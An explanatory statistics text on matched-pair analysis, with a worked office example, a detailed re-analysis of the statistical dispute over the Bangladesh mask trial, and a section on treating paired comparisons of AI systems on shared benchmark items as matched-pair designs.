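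Adjusting for baseline data can create a larger gap in power. A GLM that includes last year's success rate may remove much of the noise that a signed-rank test on the raw differences leaves in. To make the comparison fairer, the analyst can predict each outcome from the baseline data without using the treatment, average the residuals within each cluster, and apply the signed-rank test to the differences between paired clusters' averages.

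### An example with one dominant pair

Suppose a company tests a training course in eight pairs of offices. One office in each pair takes the course, and the outcome is the share of tasks its staff complete correctly. In seven pairs, each office handles 100 tasks. In the eighth, each handles 2,000. Every control office has a success rate of 50%. The differences in percentage points are:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
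|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per office | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Difference | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 | 5 | −6 | 7 | 10 |

The three negative differences have ranks 2, 4 and 6, which add up to 12 out of 36. Of the 256 possible sign patterns, 118 are at least this extreme, so the signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.46. The average difference over pairs is 1.75 points.

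The result looks very different when every task counts equally. The trained offices completed 204 more tasks correctly out of 2,700, a pooled difference of 7.6 points. A model that treats the tasks as independent gives a standard error of 1.35 points, a z-statistic of about 5.6, and a p-value of about 0.00000002.

A randomisation test can check this p-value without changing the estimate. The analyst swaps the "trained" and "control" labels within pairs in all 256 possible ways and calculates the pooled difference each time. The large pair adds or subtracts 200 tasks, while the seven small pairs together can shift the total by at most 28, so the large pair's labels always determine the sign of the pooled difference. In 104 of the 256 assignments, the difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.41.

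The GLM's p-value is tiny because the GLM treats the tasks as independent. With 2,000 tasks per office, a 10-point gap is far too large to come from chance differences in the tasks each office received. But one office may have had better staff before the course began. Only one coin flip decided which of these two offices took the course, so even thousands more tasks could not separate the effect of the course from a difference between the offices.

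Weighting every task equally also matters, because it puts most of the weight on that pair. If the analyst averages the eight differences equally but still treats tasks as independent, the p-value is 0.45. The tiny p-value therefore depends on both the weighting and the independence assumption, but only the independence assumption is an error. Weighting every task equally is legitimate, although this trial then provides very little evidence, because the pooled difference is only about as precise as an average over 1.8 equally weighted pairs.

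### Why clustering by pair is not enough here

Clustering by pair is usually the right correction, but in this example it gives a standard error of only about 2.0 points. The t-statistic is 3.8, and the p-value is 0.007 even when calculated cautiously, using a t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom.

The formula measures how far each pair's difference lies from the overall estimate. Because the large pair makes up 74% of the data, it pulls the estimate towards its own difference, and its residual is only 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 points. If the course had no effect on any task, this t-test would still be significant in 250 of the 256 possible assignments, a type I error rate of 98%.

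MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that having many clusters does not remove this danger. They cite simulations in which one cluster contained half the sample and a test at the 0.05 level rejected a true null hypothesis almost 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters. Such data occur in practice, because about half of all US corporations are registered in Delaware.

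A simple check is to leave out one pair at a time and estimate the effect again. Without any one of the small pairs, the pooled difference stays between 7.6 and 8.1 points. Without the large pair, it falls to 0.6 points. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting these estimates when one parameter is of particular interest. The changes also provide a better standard error, known as the jackknife:

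SE² = ((G − 1) / G) × Σ(β₍g₎ − β)²

Here G is the number of pairs, β is the full estimate and β₍g₎ is the estimate without pair g. The standard error is 6.6 points, which gives a t-statistic of 1.15 and a p-value of 0.29. In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, the jackknife produced fewer false positives than the usual formula, though sometimes still too many. In this example the jackknife is too cautious, because if the course had no effect, none of the 256 assignments would give a significant result.

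### How to find the cause of a disagreement

The analyst should first choose the estimand, which means deciding whose average matters and whether to measure the effect as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio. This choice should depend on the purpose of the trial, not on which option gives a smaller p-value. If the two analyses estimate different things, their results may not need to be reconciled.

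The analyst next runs a randomisation test on the GLM's own treatment estimate, refitting the model for every possible assignment, or for a random selection of several thousand, and recording the estimate each time. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* (Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming, 2023) describes a quicker method. The analyst fits the model once, assuming no treatment effect, then calculates each person's residual and subtracts the control arm's total residual from the treated arm's. The analyst repeats only this last calculation for each assignment.

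Dividing the estimate by its standard error before comparing assignments is safer. Wu and Ding, in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, show that in large trials this makes the test valid for the average null as well as the sharp null. In the office example, dividing by the pair-clustered standard error again gives a p-value of 0.41. The resulting statistic of 3.8 looked significant against a t-distribution, but many of the possible coin-flip assignments give a value at least as extreme.

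If the randomisation test gives a much larger p-value than the GLM, the GLM's standard error is the likely problem. If the two p-values are similar, the disagreement has another cause, as in the example with 40 pairs.

Finally, the analyst should move from one analysis to the other by changing one choice at a time. The first step is to run both on the same people and pairs, which shows whether missing data or dropped zeros contribute to the disagreement. The table shows the remaining steps for the offices, where both analyses already use all the data.

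| Analysis | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled difference, tasks treated as independent | 7.6 points | 0.00000002 |
| Pooled difference, randomisation test | 7.6 points | 0.41 |
| Average over pairs, randomisation test | 1.75 points | 0.43 |
| Signed-rank test | 1.75 points (Hodges-Lehmann) | 0.46 |

Replacing the standard error removes the significant result without changing the estimate. Giving pairs equal weight then reduces the estimate but hardly affects the p-value, and using ranks makes little further difference. The order of the steps can affect which one seems responsible. Giving pairs equal weight first, while still treating tasks as independent, also removes the significant result (p = 0.45). When two choices interact like this, the analyst should try the steps in both orders.

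## Why did two analyses of the Bangladesh mask trial disagree?

Using the same data, one team found that promoting face masks significantly reduced COVID-19 and another found no significant reduction. Most of the gap comes from the first team's standard error, which was probably too small. Separately, the teams disagree about whether the treated and control groups were comparable.

### The trial and its result

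*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial covering 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. The researchers paired villages with similar locations, populations and records of COVID-19 cases, and promoted masks in one village of each pair for eight weeks. Staff gave households free masks and reminded people in markets and mosques to wear them, while imams and local leaders set an example. Two thirds of the treated villages received surgical masks and the rest cloth ones. Observers saw 42.3% of adults wearing masks properly in treated villages, compared with 13.3% in control villages.

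Staff asked households about symptoms five and nine weeks after the start. They later asked for blood samples from everyone who had reported symptoms, and about 40% agreed. The main outcome was symptomatic seroprevalence, the share of people who had both symptoms and antibodies against the virus. It was 0.76% in control villages and 0.68% in treated ones.

The analysis covered 572 villages (286 pairs). Others were excluded because local governments did not cooperate or data were missing. The researchers used a Poisson GLM with a log link and an indicator for each pair, and clustered the standard errors by village. The prevalence ratio (the rate in treated villages divided by the rate in control villages) was 0.905, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.815 to 0.995. The interval just excludes 1, so the 9.5% reduction was significant at the 0.05 level.

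In the trial's preprint, *The Impact of Community Masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2021) explain that they preregistered a linear regression and added the Poisson model afterwards to express the effect as a relative risk. Both models were clustered by village, and they gave almost identical reductions.

### The re-analysis

An early version of the preprint gave infection rates but not the number of infected people. Recht (2021), a computer scientist, objected that readers could not tell how the team had averaged the rates, and showed with an invented example that the method can reverse the result. In one pair, each village has 10,000 people, with 136 cases in the treated village and 75 in the control village. In the other pair, each village has 6,000 people, with no cases in the treated village and 46 in the control village. Infections are 12% more common with treatment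 if every person counts equally, but 10% less common if the village rates are averaged.

When the researchers released their data two months later, Recht (2021) counted 1,106 symptomatic infections in the control villages and 1,086 in the treated ones, a difference of 20. He and two colleagues then applied the signed-rank test to the 286 pairs. The table gives the main results from their paper, *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* (Chikina, Pegden and Recht, 2022).

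| Outcome | Treated villages compared with control | Signed-rank p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of symptomatic infection | −8.7% | 0.24 |
| Number of symptomatic infections | −1.8% | 0.97 |
| Rate of symptoms | −10% | 0.004 |
| Number of people with symptoms | −3.8% | 0.42 |
| Number of households mapped | +4.5% | 0.007 |
| Share of mapped households that staff reached | +2.8% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Number of people enrolled | +8.6% | 0.000005 |

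The trial's main outcome was not significant, but the difference in how many households staff reached was highly significant. An earlier version, *A note on sampling biases in the Bangladesh mask trial* (Chikina, Pegden and Recht, 2021), gave a p-value of 10⁻¹¹ for the difference in households reached.

### Why the rate fell when the count barely moved

The treated villages had 170,497 enrolled people and the control villages had 156,938. The treated arm had 1.8% fewer cases among 8.6% more people, which gives a prevalence ratio of 0.982/1.086, or 0.904. Most of the reduction in the rate comes from the treated arm's larger enrollment. At the control arm's rate, the treated villages would have had about 1,202 cases instead of 1,086.

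*Jason Abaluck writes me about masks and the Bangladesh RCT study*, a letter to the blog Marginal Revolution, defends the use of rates. Abaluck points out that the treated villages had more people who could fall ill, so comparing raw counts hides part of the benefit. His team had registered an analysis of rates and chosen the sample size for it. Counts also have less power, because they vary with village population as well as with infection. He calls the switch to counts "reverse p-hacking" and puts the number of cases prevented at 105, or 9.5% of the control arm's 1,106.

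His point about power is correct. The difference in counts within a pair includes any difference in village size, so the p-value of 0.97 is very weak evidence that masks do nothing. However, the signed-rank test on the rates was not significant either (p = 0.24), while the GLM gave a p-value below 0.05. The choice between counts and rates can't explain that disagreement.

### The standard error explains most of the gap

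Both analyses were paired, so breaking the matches does not explain the gap.

The likely problem is that the GLM combined pair indicators with standard errors clustered by village. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar showed that this combination roughly halves the estimated variance. The exception for very small clusters does not apply, because the villages averaged more than 500 people.

The published interval is enough for a rough check, though this does not replace re-analysing the data. The interval extends 0.090 on either side of the estimate of 0.905, which implies a standard error of 0.046. The estimate is 0.095 below 1, so z is 0.095/0.046, or about 2.07, and the p-value is 0.04. Multiplying the standard error by 1.414 reduces z to 1.46, raises the p-value to 0.14, and widens the interval to 0.78–1.03.

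The same check on the logarithmic scale gives a p-value of 0.16. If one village in every pair had twice as many people as its partner, the correction would be slightly smaller and the p-value would be 0.12. All these figures assume that the published interval uses the village-clustered standard errors the researchers describe. No one appears to have published a re-analysis that clusters by pair.

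Abaluck and colleagues published a randomisation test of the GLM's estimate, in a note to their main results table, to check whether the type of clustering mattered. It gave a p-value of 0.070 with controls for baseline mask-wearing and symptoms, and 0.074 without. Even at face value, neither result is significant at the 0.05 level.

Chikina and colleagues read these p-values as one-sided, which would make the two-sided value about 0.14. Doubling the one-sided value is correct because swapping the labels in every pair reverses the sign of the estimated log prevalence ratio, so the two tails of the distribution are equal. Their reading also fits the rough check, which used a different method and gave a two-sided p-value of 0.14.

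The table moves from the published GLM to the signed-rank test on counts.

| Analysis | Change in symptomatic infection | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, clustered by village | −9.5% | 0.04 |
| GLM, standard error multiplied by 1.414 (rough check) | −9.5% | 0.14 |
| GLM, randomisation test (critics' reading) | −9.5% | 0.14 |
| Signed-rank test on village rates | −8.7% | 0.24 |
| Signed-rank test on village counts | −1.8% | 0.97 |

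Correcting the standard error makes the result non-significant, without changing the estimate or using ranks. The remaining gap between the p-values, 0.14 and 0.24, is unsurprising because the two tests differ in how they weight villages and treat large differences. Recht's concern about averaging was reasonable but mattered little here, since both ways of averaging give a reduction of about 9%.

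Registering the analysis in advance is good evidence that the researchers did not choose village clustering because it gave a significant result, but a planned standard error can still be too small. The correction leaves their best estimate unchanged at a reduction of about 10%, the figure Abaluck gave in a later interview, *A conversation with Jason Abaluck, Professor, Economics, Yale University School of Management*. The widened interval is compatible with both no effect and a reduction of a fifth, so it would be equally wrong to conclude that promoting masks did not work.

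### Another 0.14, from an unpaired calculation

Before the re-analysis, Recht, in *The cult of statistical significance and the Bangladesh Mask RCT*, had calculated a p-value of 0.14 by a different method. A test that treats all the villagers as independent gives a one-sided p-value of 0.009. Using data from the control villages, Recht estimated the intracluster correlation at 0.007. The trial had 570 people per village on average, so the design effect is

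1 + (570 − 1) × 0.007 ≈ 5

Clustering therefore reduces the effective sample size from more than 340,000 people to just under 70,000. Dividing the z-statistic by √5 raises the one-sided p-value to 0.14, and the confidence interval for the risk ratio becomes 0.75 to 1.09.

The match with the other 0.14 is a coincidence, because Recht's figure is a one-sided p-value, and doubling it gives about 0.29. Recht's calculation also ignores the pairs, so it is probably too cautious. On the log scale, Recht's standard error is about 0.096, and the rough pair-clustered one is 0.072. If both are roughly right, pairing removed about 44% of the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between the outcomes of paired villages.

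Recht's data also contain a small mismatch. The populations, 163,861 and 178,322, cover all 600 villages, but the 2,192 cases come only from the 286 pairs with outcome data. Correcting this changes the risk ratio only from 0.902 to 0.904.

### Villages without cases and repeated randomisation

The GLM analysis dropped 34 villages with 17,377 people because neither village in each pair had a symptomatic infection. Recht objected that dropping villages without cases exaggerates how common infection was. An average over the remaining villages would do so, but the published rates of 0.68% and 0.76% in the two arms match the full sample, in which 2,192 of 304,726 people (0.72%) were cases.

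Dropping these 17 empty pairs does not change the GLM's prevalence ratio either, and the signed-rank test also drops them under Wilcoxon's rule. They are therefore not a plausible reason for the disagreement.

The way the trial's researchers assigned the treatment adds a subtler complication. According to Chikina and colleagues, the trial's researchers generated 50 complete assignments and chose the one that best balanced earlier case rates and trends between the arms, rather than simply flipping one coin per pair. An ordinary randomisation test includes assignments that this procedure would probably have rejected. An exact test would repeat the procedure, drawing 50 assignments each time and keeping the best.

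If earlier case rates predict later ones, choosing a balanced assignment makes the estimated effect less variable than random assignment by coin flip would. The ordinary test then overstates the noise, and the true p-value could be somewhat below 0.14. How far below depends on how well the earlier data predicted infections during the trial and how much of that information the pairing had already used.

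Choosing among 50 assignments could also have made some unrelated imbalance more likely. The chance that at least one of 50 assignments has a rare property is at most 50 times the chance that a single one has it, so Chikina and colleagues note that the worst case would multiply a p-value by 50. The p-value for the number of households mapped would then rise from 0.007 to 0.36, which is unremarkable. The p-value for the share of households reached would still be below 10⁻¹⁰, so the difference in whom staff reached is not an accident of the randomisation.

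### Symptoms and subgroups

Abaluck's strongest reply concerns symptoms, which were much more common than confirmed infections and so gave a more precise estimate. The prevalence ratio for COVID-like symptoms was 0.884 (interval 0.834 to 0.934), a reduction of 11.6%, or about 1,500 fewer people with symptoms.

For reported symptoms, the choice of test does not change the conclusion. Multiplying the standard error by 1.414 widens the interval to 0.81–0.95, which still excludes 1, and the signed-rank test on the symptom rate gives a p-value of 0.004. If statistical noise were the only problem, the trial would provide good evidence that promoting masks reduced reported symptoms.

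The evidence for particular types of mask is weaker. Abaluck and colleagues reported clear evidence that surgical masks reduced symptomatic infection, with a prevalence ratio of 0.889 and an interval from 0.780 to 0.997. The same rough correction gives a p-value of about 0.16, and the signed-rank test gives 0.38. Even the published interval for cloth masks included 1.

The researchers also ran an analysis that included people with symptoms who had refused a blood test, instead of leaving them out, and assumed they had antibodies at the average rate for people with symptoms. The reduction was then significant for both types of mask, at 13% for surgical and 11% for cloth. But about 60% of people with symptoms had given no blood, so much of the added precision comes from the symptom reports, and these estimates are not independent confirmation that masks prevented infection.

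The largest reported effect was in people over 60 in surgical mask villages, where symptomatic infection fell by 35%, with an interval for the ratio from 0.45 to 0.85. Recht argued that this result was also not significant after allowing for clustering, because a design effect of 5 gave a p-value of 0.13. That design effect is too large for this subgroup because it is based on 570 people per village, while these villages had only about 81 enrolled people over 60 each. With the same intracluster correlation, the design effect is about 1.6, and the two-sided p-value from Recht's counts is about 0.03.

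The subgroup result is still uncertain. There were eight combinations of age group and mask type, so a p-value of 0.03 in one of them is not surprising. The team had registered an analysis by decade of age that did not separate the types of mask. When Chikina and colleagues applied signed-rank tests to people over 60, the smallest p-value they found for the infection rate was 0.077.

### The dispute over enrolment

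All of these tests assume that the intervention did not affect who enrolled. If it did, the two arms may differ for reasons unrelated to masks, and even a very small p-value would not show that masks caused the difference.

To enroll households, staff first mapped those in each village, supposedly without knowing which villages would receive masks. They then visited the households to ask for consent, bringing masks in treated villages, so they knew which villages were treated. They recorded households as absent 1.4 times as often in control villages as in treated villages, and as having no eligible member present 2.2 times as often.

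Recht initially described this as a difference in consent, with 95% of households consenting in treated villages and 92% in control villages. The later breakdown shows that the difference came mostly from which households staff counted as reached. Among the households they reached, consent rates differed by only 0.13% (p = 0.12).

Abaluck and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance. They suggested that staff tried harder to enrol borderline households when they had masks to give away, and that some families described teenagers as 18 to get more masks. Their results held when they left out everyone aged 18 to 30. But according to Chikina and colleagues, the checks in the trial's supplement accounted for only a quarter of the difference in population.

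Chikina and colleagues first proposed comparing counts as a conservative solution, in line with the intention-to-treat principle that everyone randomised belongs in the analysis. But staff asked only enrolled households about symptoms, so infections in the households they missed were not counted. Enrolling more people in treated villages would have uncovered more cases there. The comparison therefore isn't a true intention-to-treat analysis and tends to understate any benefit of masks.

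The comparison of rates has the opposite problem if the additional people in treated villages were unusually healthy or unlikely to report symptoms. The treated arm had 13,559 more people than the control arm. To see how much this could matter, suppose that all of these additional people enrolled only because staff had masks to offer, and everyone else was comparable across the two arms. The table shows the reduction in symptomatic infection among everyone else for different rates of symptomatic infection among the additional people.

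| Infection rate of the additional people, compared with the control arm | Reduction among everyone else |
|---|---|
| The same | 10% |
| 72% as high | 8% |
| Half as high | 6% |
| Zero | 2% |

The second row uses the rate for adults under 40 in control villages, which was 0.55%, compared with 0.76% for all ages. If the additional people differed only in being younger, the bias would be small. It would explain most of the effect only if they had almost no symptomatic infections. Part of the imbalance may also reflect real differences in village size, which would not bias the rates.

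Chikina and colleagues concede that a large difference between the additional people and other villagers may be unlikely. They argue more broadly that the intervention changed people's behaviour enough to produce a 9% difference in enrolment, so it could also have produced a difference of that size in reported symptoms. This concern is serious because both health outcomes depend on what villagers told staff who could see which villages had masks, although the similarity of the two percentages does not show that the intervention had this effect.

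The share of people with symptoms who agreed to give blood was about the same in both arms, and so was the share of samples that tested positive. The whole reduction in symptomatic infections therefore came from fewer people reporting symptoms in treated villages. Masks could cause this pattern by preventing COVID-19 and other respiratory infections in similar proportions. But it would also appear if about one in ten people with symptoms in treated villages didn't report them. Antibodies from infections before the trial make the two explanations harder to tell apart, because a person with an old infection and a new cold would count as a case.

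Abaluck accepts reporting bias is possible but argues its direction is unclear. People surrounded by masks might pay more attention to their symptoms, which would hide part of the benefit, or they might worry less and forget mild ones, which would exaggerate it. He also points to larger reductions in villages where mask-wearing rose more. However, the team had not registered that comparison in advance, and villages where people readily adopted masks may have differed in other ways.

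Abaluck wrote that his team had funding to repeat the study and take blood from people with and without symptoms. Testing both groups would remove the dependence on reported symptoms, if similar people in both arms agreed to give blood. Staff would also need to enrol households before anyone knew which villages would receive masks, to prevent the imbalance in enrolment.

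## Are two AI systems run on the same tasks a matched-pair trial?

Running two AI systems on the same tasks is only partly like a matched-pair trial. When researchers compare two systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, both systems attempt every item (a question, prompt or task). Each item yields a pair of scores, so analysts can apply any test on pair differences. But the comparison lacks the random assignment within pairs that makes those tests exact in a trial.

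| | Matched-pair cluster trial | Two AI systems on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Two similar clusters | Two attempts at the same item |
| Match | Close at best | Identical in difficulty |
| Assignment | A coin flip picks the treated cluster | Both systems attempt every item |
| Outcomes observed | One of each cluster's two potential outcomes | Both outcomes for every item |
| Sources of chance | The coin flips | The choice of items and the randomness of the outputs |
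| Independent units | Pairs | Items, or families of related items |

In a trial, the coin flip guards against unmeasured differences between villages. A benchmark doesn't need this protection because both systems get the same items, but the systems' working conditions can still differ. A coding agent, for example, consists of a model and a harness, the software that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and 169 programming tasks the same and changed only the harness settings. When the model had little room for text in its working memory, the change raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. If two models run in different harnesses, the pair differences reflect the combined effect of model and harness.

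### What justifies a test without a coin flip?

Suppose system A solves 60 of 100 hand-picked items and system B solves 50. A alone solves 15 items and B alone solves 5, so McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.041. How to interpret this p-value depends on the source of the randomness.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that a benchmark's items are a random draw from an unseen, infinite population. Under that assumption, a small p-value is evidence that A is better on average over the whole population, including items the benchmark's makers could have drawn but didn't. If the items were hand-picked, the assumption needs an argument, such as a documented rule for collecting them. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) applies a strict standard to the agents on several benchmarks. The results describe only the agents tested unless there is a sampling frame,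 which defines the population and how its members were drawn, or a good reason to treat the agents as interchangeable, and the same reasoning applies to items.

Randomness in the outputs can justify the test even when the items were hand-picked. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a system may solve an item on one run and fail on the next. If the runs are independent, the p-value of 0.041 is for the hypothesis that A and B have the same chance of success on each of these 100 items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two cases where a conclusion about specific items is enough: a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. Most evaluators, however, want to know about an ability that extends beyond the items they used.

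Researchers in language processing often justify the paired permutation test by arguing that the systems' labels can be swapped. In *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022), the null hypothesis is that a system's label carries no information about the quality of its outputs. If so, swapping A's and B's outputs on any item gives an equally likely set of results, so the analyst recalculates the difference between the systems for every pattern of swaps. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* used this kind of test to compare two methods of finding grammatical relations in text. It listed every pattern when the methods differed on up to 20 responses, and drew 1,048,576 random patterns when they differed on more.

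The arithmetic is the same as in a randomisation test, but the justification is different. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) points out that "randomization" refers to a physical act of assignment and "permutation" to a step in a calculation. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, also separate the two kinds of test because they rest on different mathematical reasoning. Swapping labels on a benchmark gives a permutation test, so the analyst must explain why the swapped results were as likely as the observed ones. It is enough that the two systems have equal chances of success on each item and that the runs are independent. It is also enough that the items are a random sample from a population in which the differences between the systems are symmetric about zero.

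None of this helps if each system always gives the same answer to the same item and we are interested only in these items. A solves ten more of them than B, and a rerun would give exactly the same scores. The hypothesis that the two systems behave alike is false if they differ on even one item, so a p-value adds nothing to this result.

### Item noise and run noise

The two sources of chance contribute separately to the variance. Let x_A and x_B be the average scores that systems A and B would get on an item over endless runs. If each system attempts each of n independent items K times, the average difference d̄ has variance

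Var(d̄) = ω²/n + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(nK)

where

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the systems varies from item to item, so ω²/n is the item noise. The run noise comes from σ_A² and σ_B², which measure how much each system's score on the same item varies from run to run, averaged over items. Adding items reduces both kinds of noise, but adding runs per item reduces only the run noise.

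Suppose that each system's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and that the two systems' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Then σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6 and ω² is 1/12. (In a similar example Miller gives ω² as 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12.) With 200 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per item | For conclusions about the population of items | For conclusions about these 200 items |
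|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 0 |

The ordinary paired standard error, calculated from one average difference per item, estimates the middle column. It is therefore too large for a conclusion about these 200 items alone, just as the paired t-test is too conservative when a treatment's effect varies between pairs of villages.

The opposite mistake is to run the whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the total scores as the only measure of uncertainty. This spread measures run noise but not item noise. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for this reason.

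Another mistake is to count runs as items. Ten runs on each of 200 items give 2,000 differences, but the ten differences on an item here have an intracluster correlation of 0.2. The design effect is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the standard error is 2.4 points. A formula that treats all 2,000 differences as independent gives 1.4 points, which would be right for 2,000 different items with one run each. If the systems were equally good over the whole population, a test using the smaller standard error would give a significant result about 24% of the time.

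The remedy is to average each system's runs on a task before comparing the systems. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) ran each programming task three times in each condition, averaged the three results and calculated one difference per task, so its signed-rank tests had about 100 differences, not 300. Pairing individual runs instead would be arbitrary, since A's first run has no special connection with B's first run.

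Wang found that run noise is typically larger than item noise in comparisons between language models, which makes averaging repeated runs worthwhile. Miller advises against trying to remove run noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and at the normal temperature its chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer. This removes the run variance but raises the item variance to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging can no longer reduce it. Wang saw a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a benchmark of questions about computer code, where run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

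### Which items belong to the same cluster?

Items form a cluster when the benchmark's makers sampled them together or when they share material. Common examples are questions about one passage, tasks from one code repository, prompts built from one template and translations of one problem. Miller calculated the ratio by which clustering increases the standard error of a single model's score. The last column of the table applies the design-effect formula to his ratios, assuming equal cluster sizes.

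| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered standard error divided by naive one | Implied intracluster correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in 10 languages | 1.88 | 0.28 |

At least for DROP and MGSM, these correlations are much higher than the 0.05 to 0.07 among neighbours in the Bangladeshi nutrition trial. But they are correlations between scores, and a comparison of two systems depends on the correlation between differences in score. If a passage is hard for both systems, its difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The differences are still correlated if one system tends to do relatively well on all the questions about a particular passage. The analyst should therefore calculate the clustered standard error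 from the differences.

If the system starts afresh on each item, clustering affects item noise but not run noise, so a conclusion about a fixed set of items needs no correction for it. For conclusions about new items, clustering is a bigger problem in a benchmark than in a trial. A trial randomizes treatment separately within each pair, which makes the signs of the pair differences independent under the sharp null. A benchmark has no such randomization, so the signs of the differences on 20 tasks from the same repository may be correlated.

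One of Lewis's comparisons shows how much this can matter. On 183 tasks from FeatureBench, a benchmark of adding features to software, the average share of required tests that the model's code newly passed rose from 23.9% to 30.7% with the changed harness. The score was higher on 61 tasks, lower on 26 and tied on 96, so the sign test gives a p-value of 0.00022. Averaging the differences within each repository and testing the signs of those averages gives a p-value of 0.096. The evidence for an improvement on new repositories is therefore much weaker than 0.00022 suggests. The larger p-value does not prove that the first test was wrong, because the second test also discards information by counting a repository with many tasks the same as one with few.

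Paraphrases of the same question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. To check this procedure, it also compares two sets of outputs from the same model, where there is no true difference. Another option is a mixed model with a random effect for each cluster. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), this gives the same variance as Miller's formula if all items in a cluster are equally correlated. If some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, the mixed model is only an approximation, but Miller's formula still estimates the right variance.

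### How many models does a safety test cover?

Testing a safety intervention on 10,000 prompts with only one model gives a precise estimate of the intervention's effect on that model, but little evidence about its effect on any other.

The effects can differ considerably between models. Lewis's harness change raised the average test scores of four models by 21, 20, 15 and 6 points. *SafeRI* (2026) tested a method that intervenes when a vision-language model begins to produce harmful output. The average safety score rose by 2.32 points on one model and by 0.71, 1.16 and 0.78 on three others. Even with gains on all four models, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. Three of SafeRI's four models also belong to the same family, Qwen3.5, so they are hardly independent.

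Even the direction of an effect may change. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), an intervention on groups of simulated agents reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese when the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Two other models also showed the benefit in English but not the harm in Japanese, a difference that more Japanese conversations with Llama could not have revealed.

If the intervention involves training, the training itself is another source of random variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds gave different safety results. It recommends that reviewers weigh single results for five models against five runs of one model. Five runs give a firmer conclusion about one model, while testing five models gives some idea of whether the intervention works on others.

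### When do tasks have to be matched instead of reused?

Researchers can run both systems on the same item if the second attempt starts from exactly the same state as the first. If it can't, they need a true matched-pair trial, in which they match similar tasks in advance, flip a coin to decide which system gets which task in each pair, and analyse the differences within pairs.

Some tasks can only be done once, so the same task cannot be measured under both conditions. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), software developers listed real issues they planned to fix and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each issue decided whether they could use AI. The study did not pair the issues, but forecasts like these would be a natural basis for matching them.

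An agent that keeps its memory presents a different problem, because one attempt can affect the next. *MemBodied* (2026) tested a robot-control model with its memory either cleared before each attempt or carried over from earlier ones. Carrying memory over cut the average success rate from 50.0% to 36.8%, although the model had only been trained with cleared memory. An agent that repeats a task may do worse because of its carried-over memory, or better because it remembers the solution. Evaluators can often avoid the problem by using a fresh copy of the agent for the second attempt, which is impossible with people.

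Copying doesn't make the tasks independent if the memory is what's being tested. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a coding agent works through 500 tasks in a fixed order and keeps its memory between them. A lucky early success may affect dozens of later tasks, so run noise is not independent across tasks. The independent unit for run noise is the whole sequence, which the experiment runs four times per configuration.

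Agents that share an environment can also affect each other's results, for example by editing the same files or trading in the same market. The remedy, as in trials for infectious diseases, is to assign whole environments to one system or the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends assigning whole teams or classes when members of the control group may pick up AI methods from colleagues.

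People in a study also learn from their first attempt. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) therefore gave each participant two different programming tasks, one with AI and one without. It randomly assigned participants to one of four sequences, which balanced the order of the tasks and the order of the conditions. This is a crossover trial, in which each person serves as their own match and the order is random.

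A long break between sessions may also help. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) separated its two sessions by 28 days and found no significant carryover (p = 0.55). This is weak evidence against carryover, because the test compares the 27 people who finished in one order with the 24 who finished in the other, which is less precise than comparing each person with themselves.

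### The Kenyan trial of an AI clinical assistant

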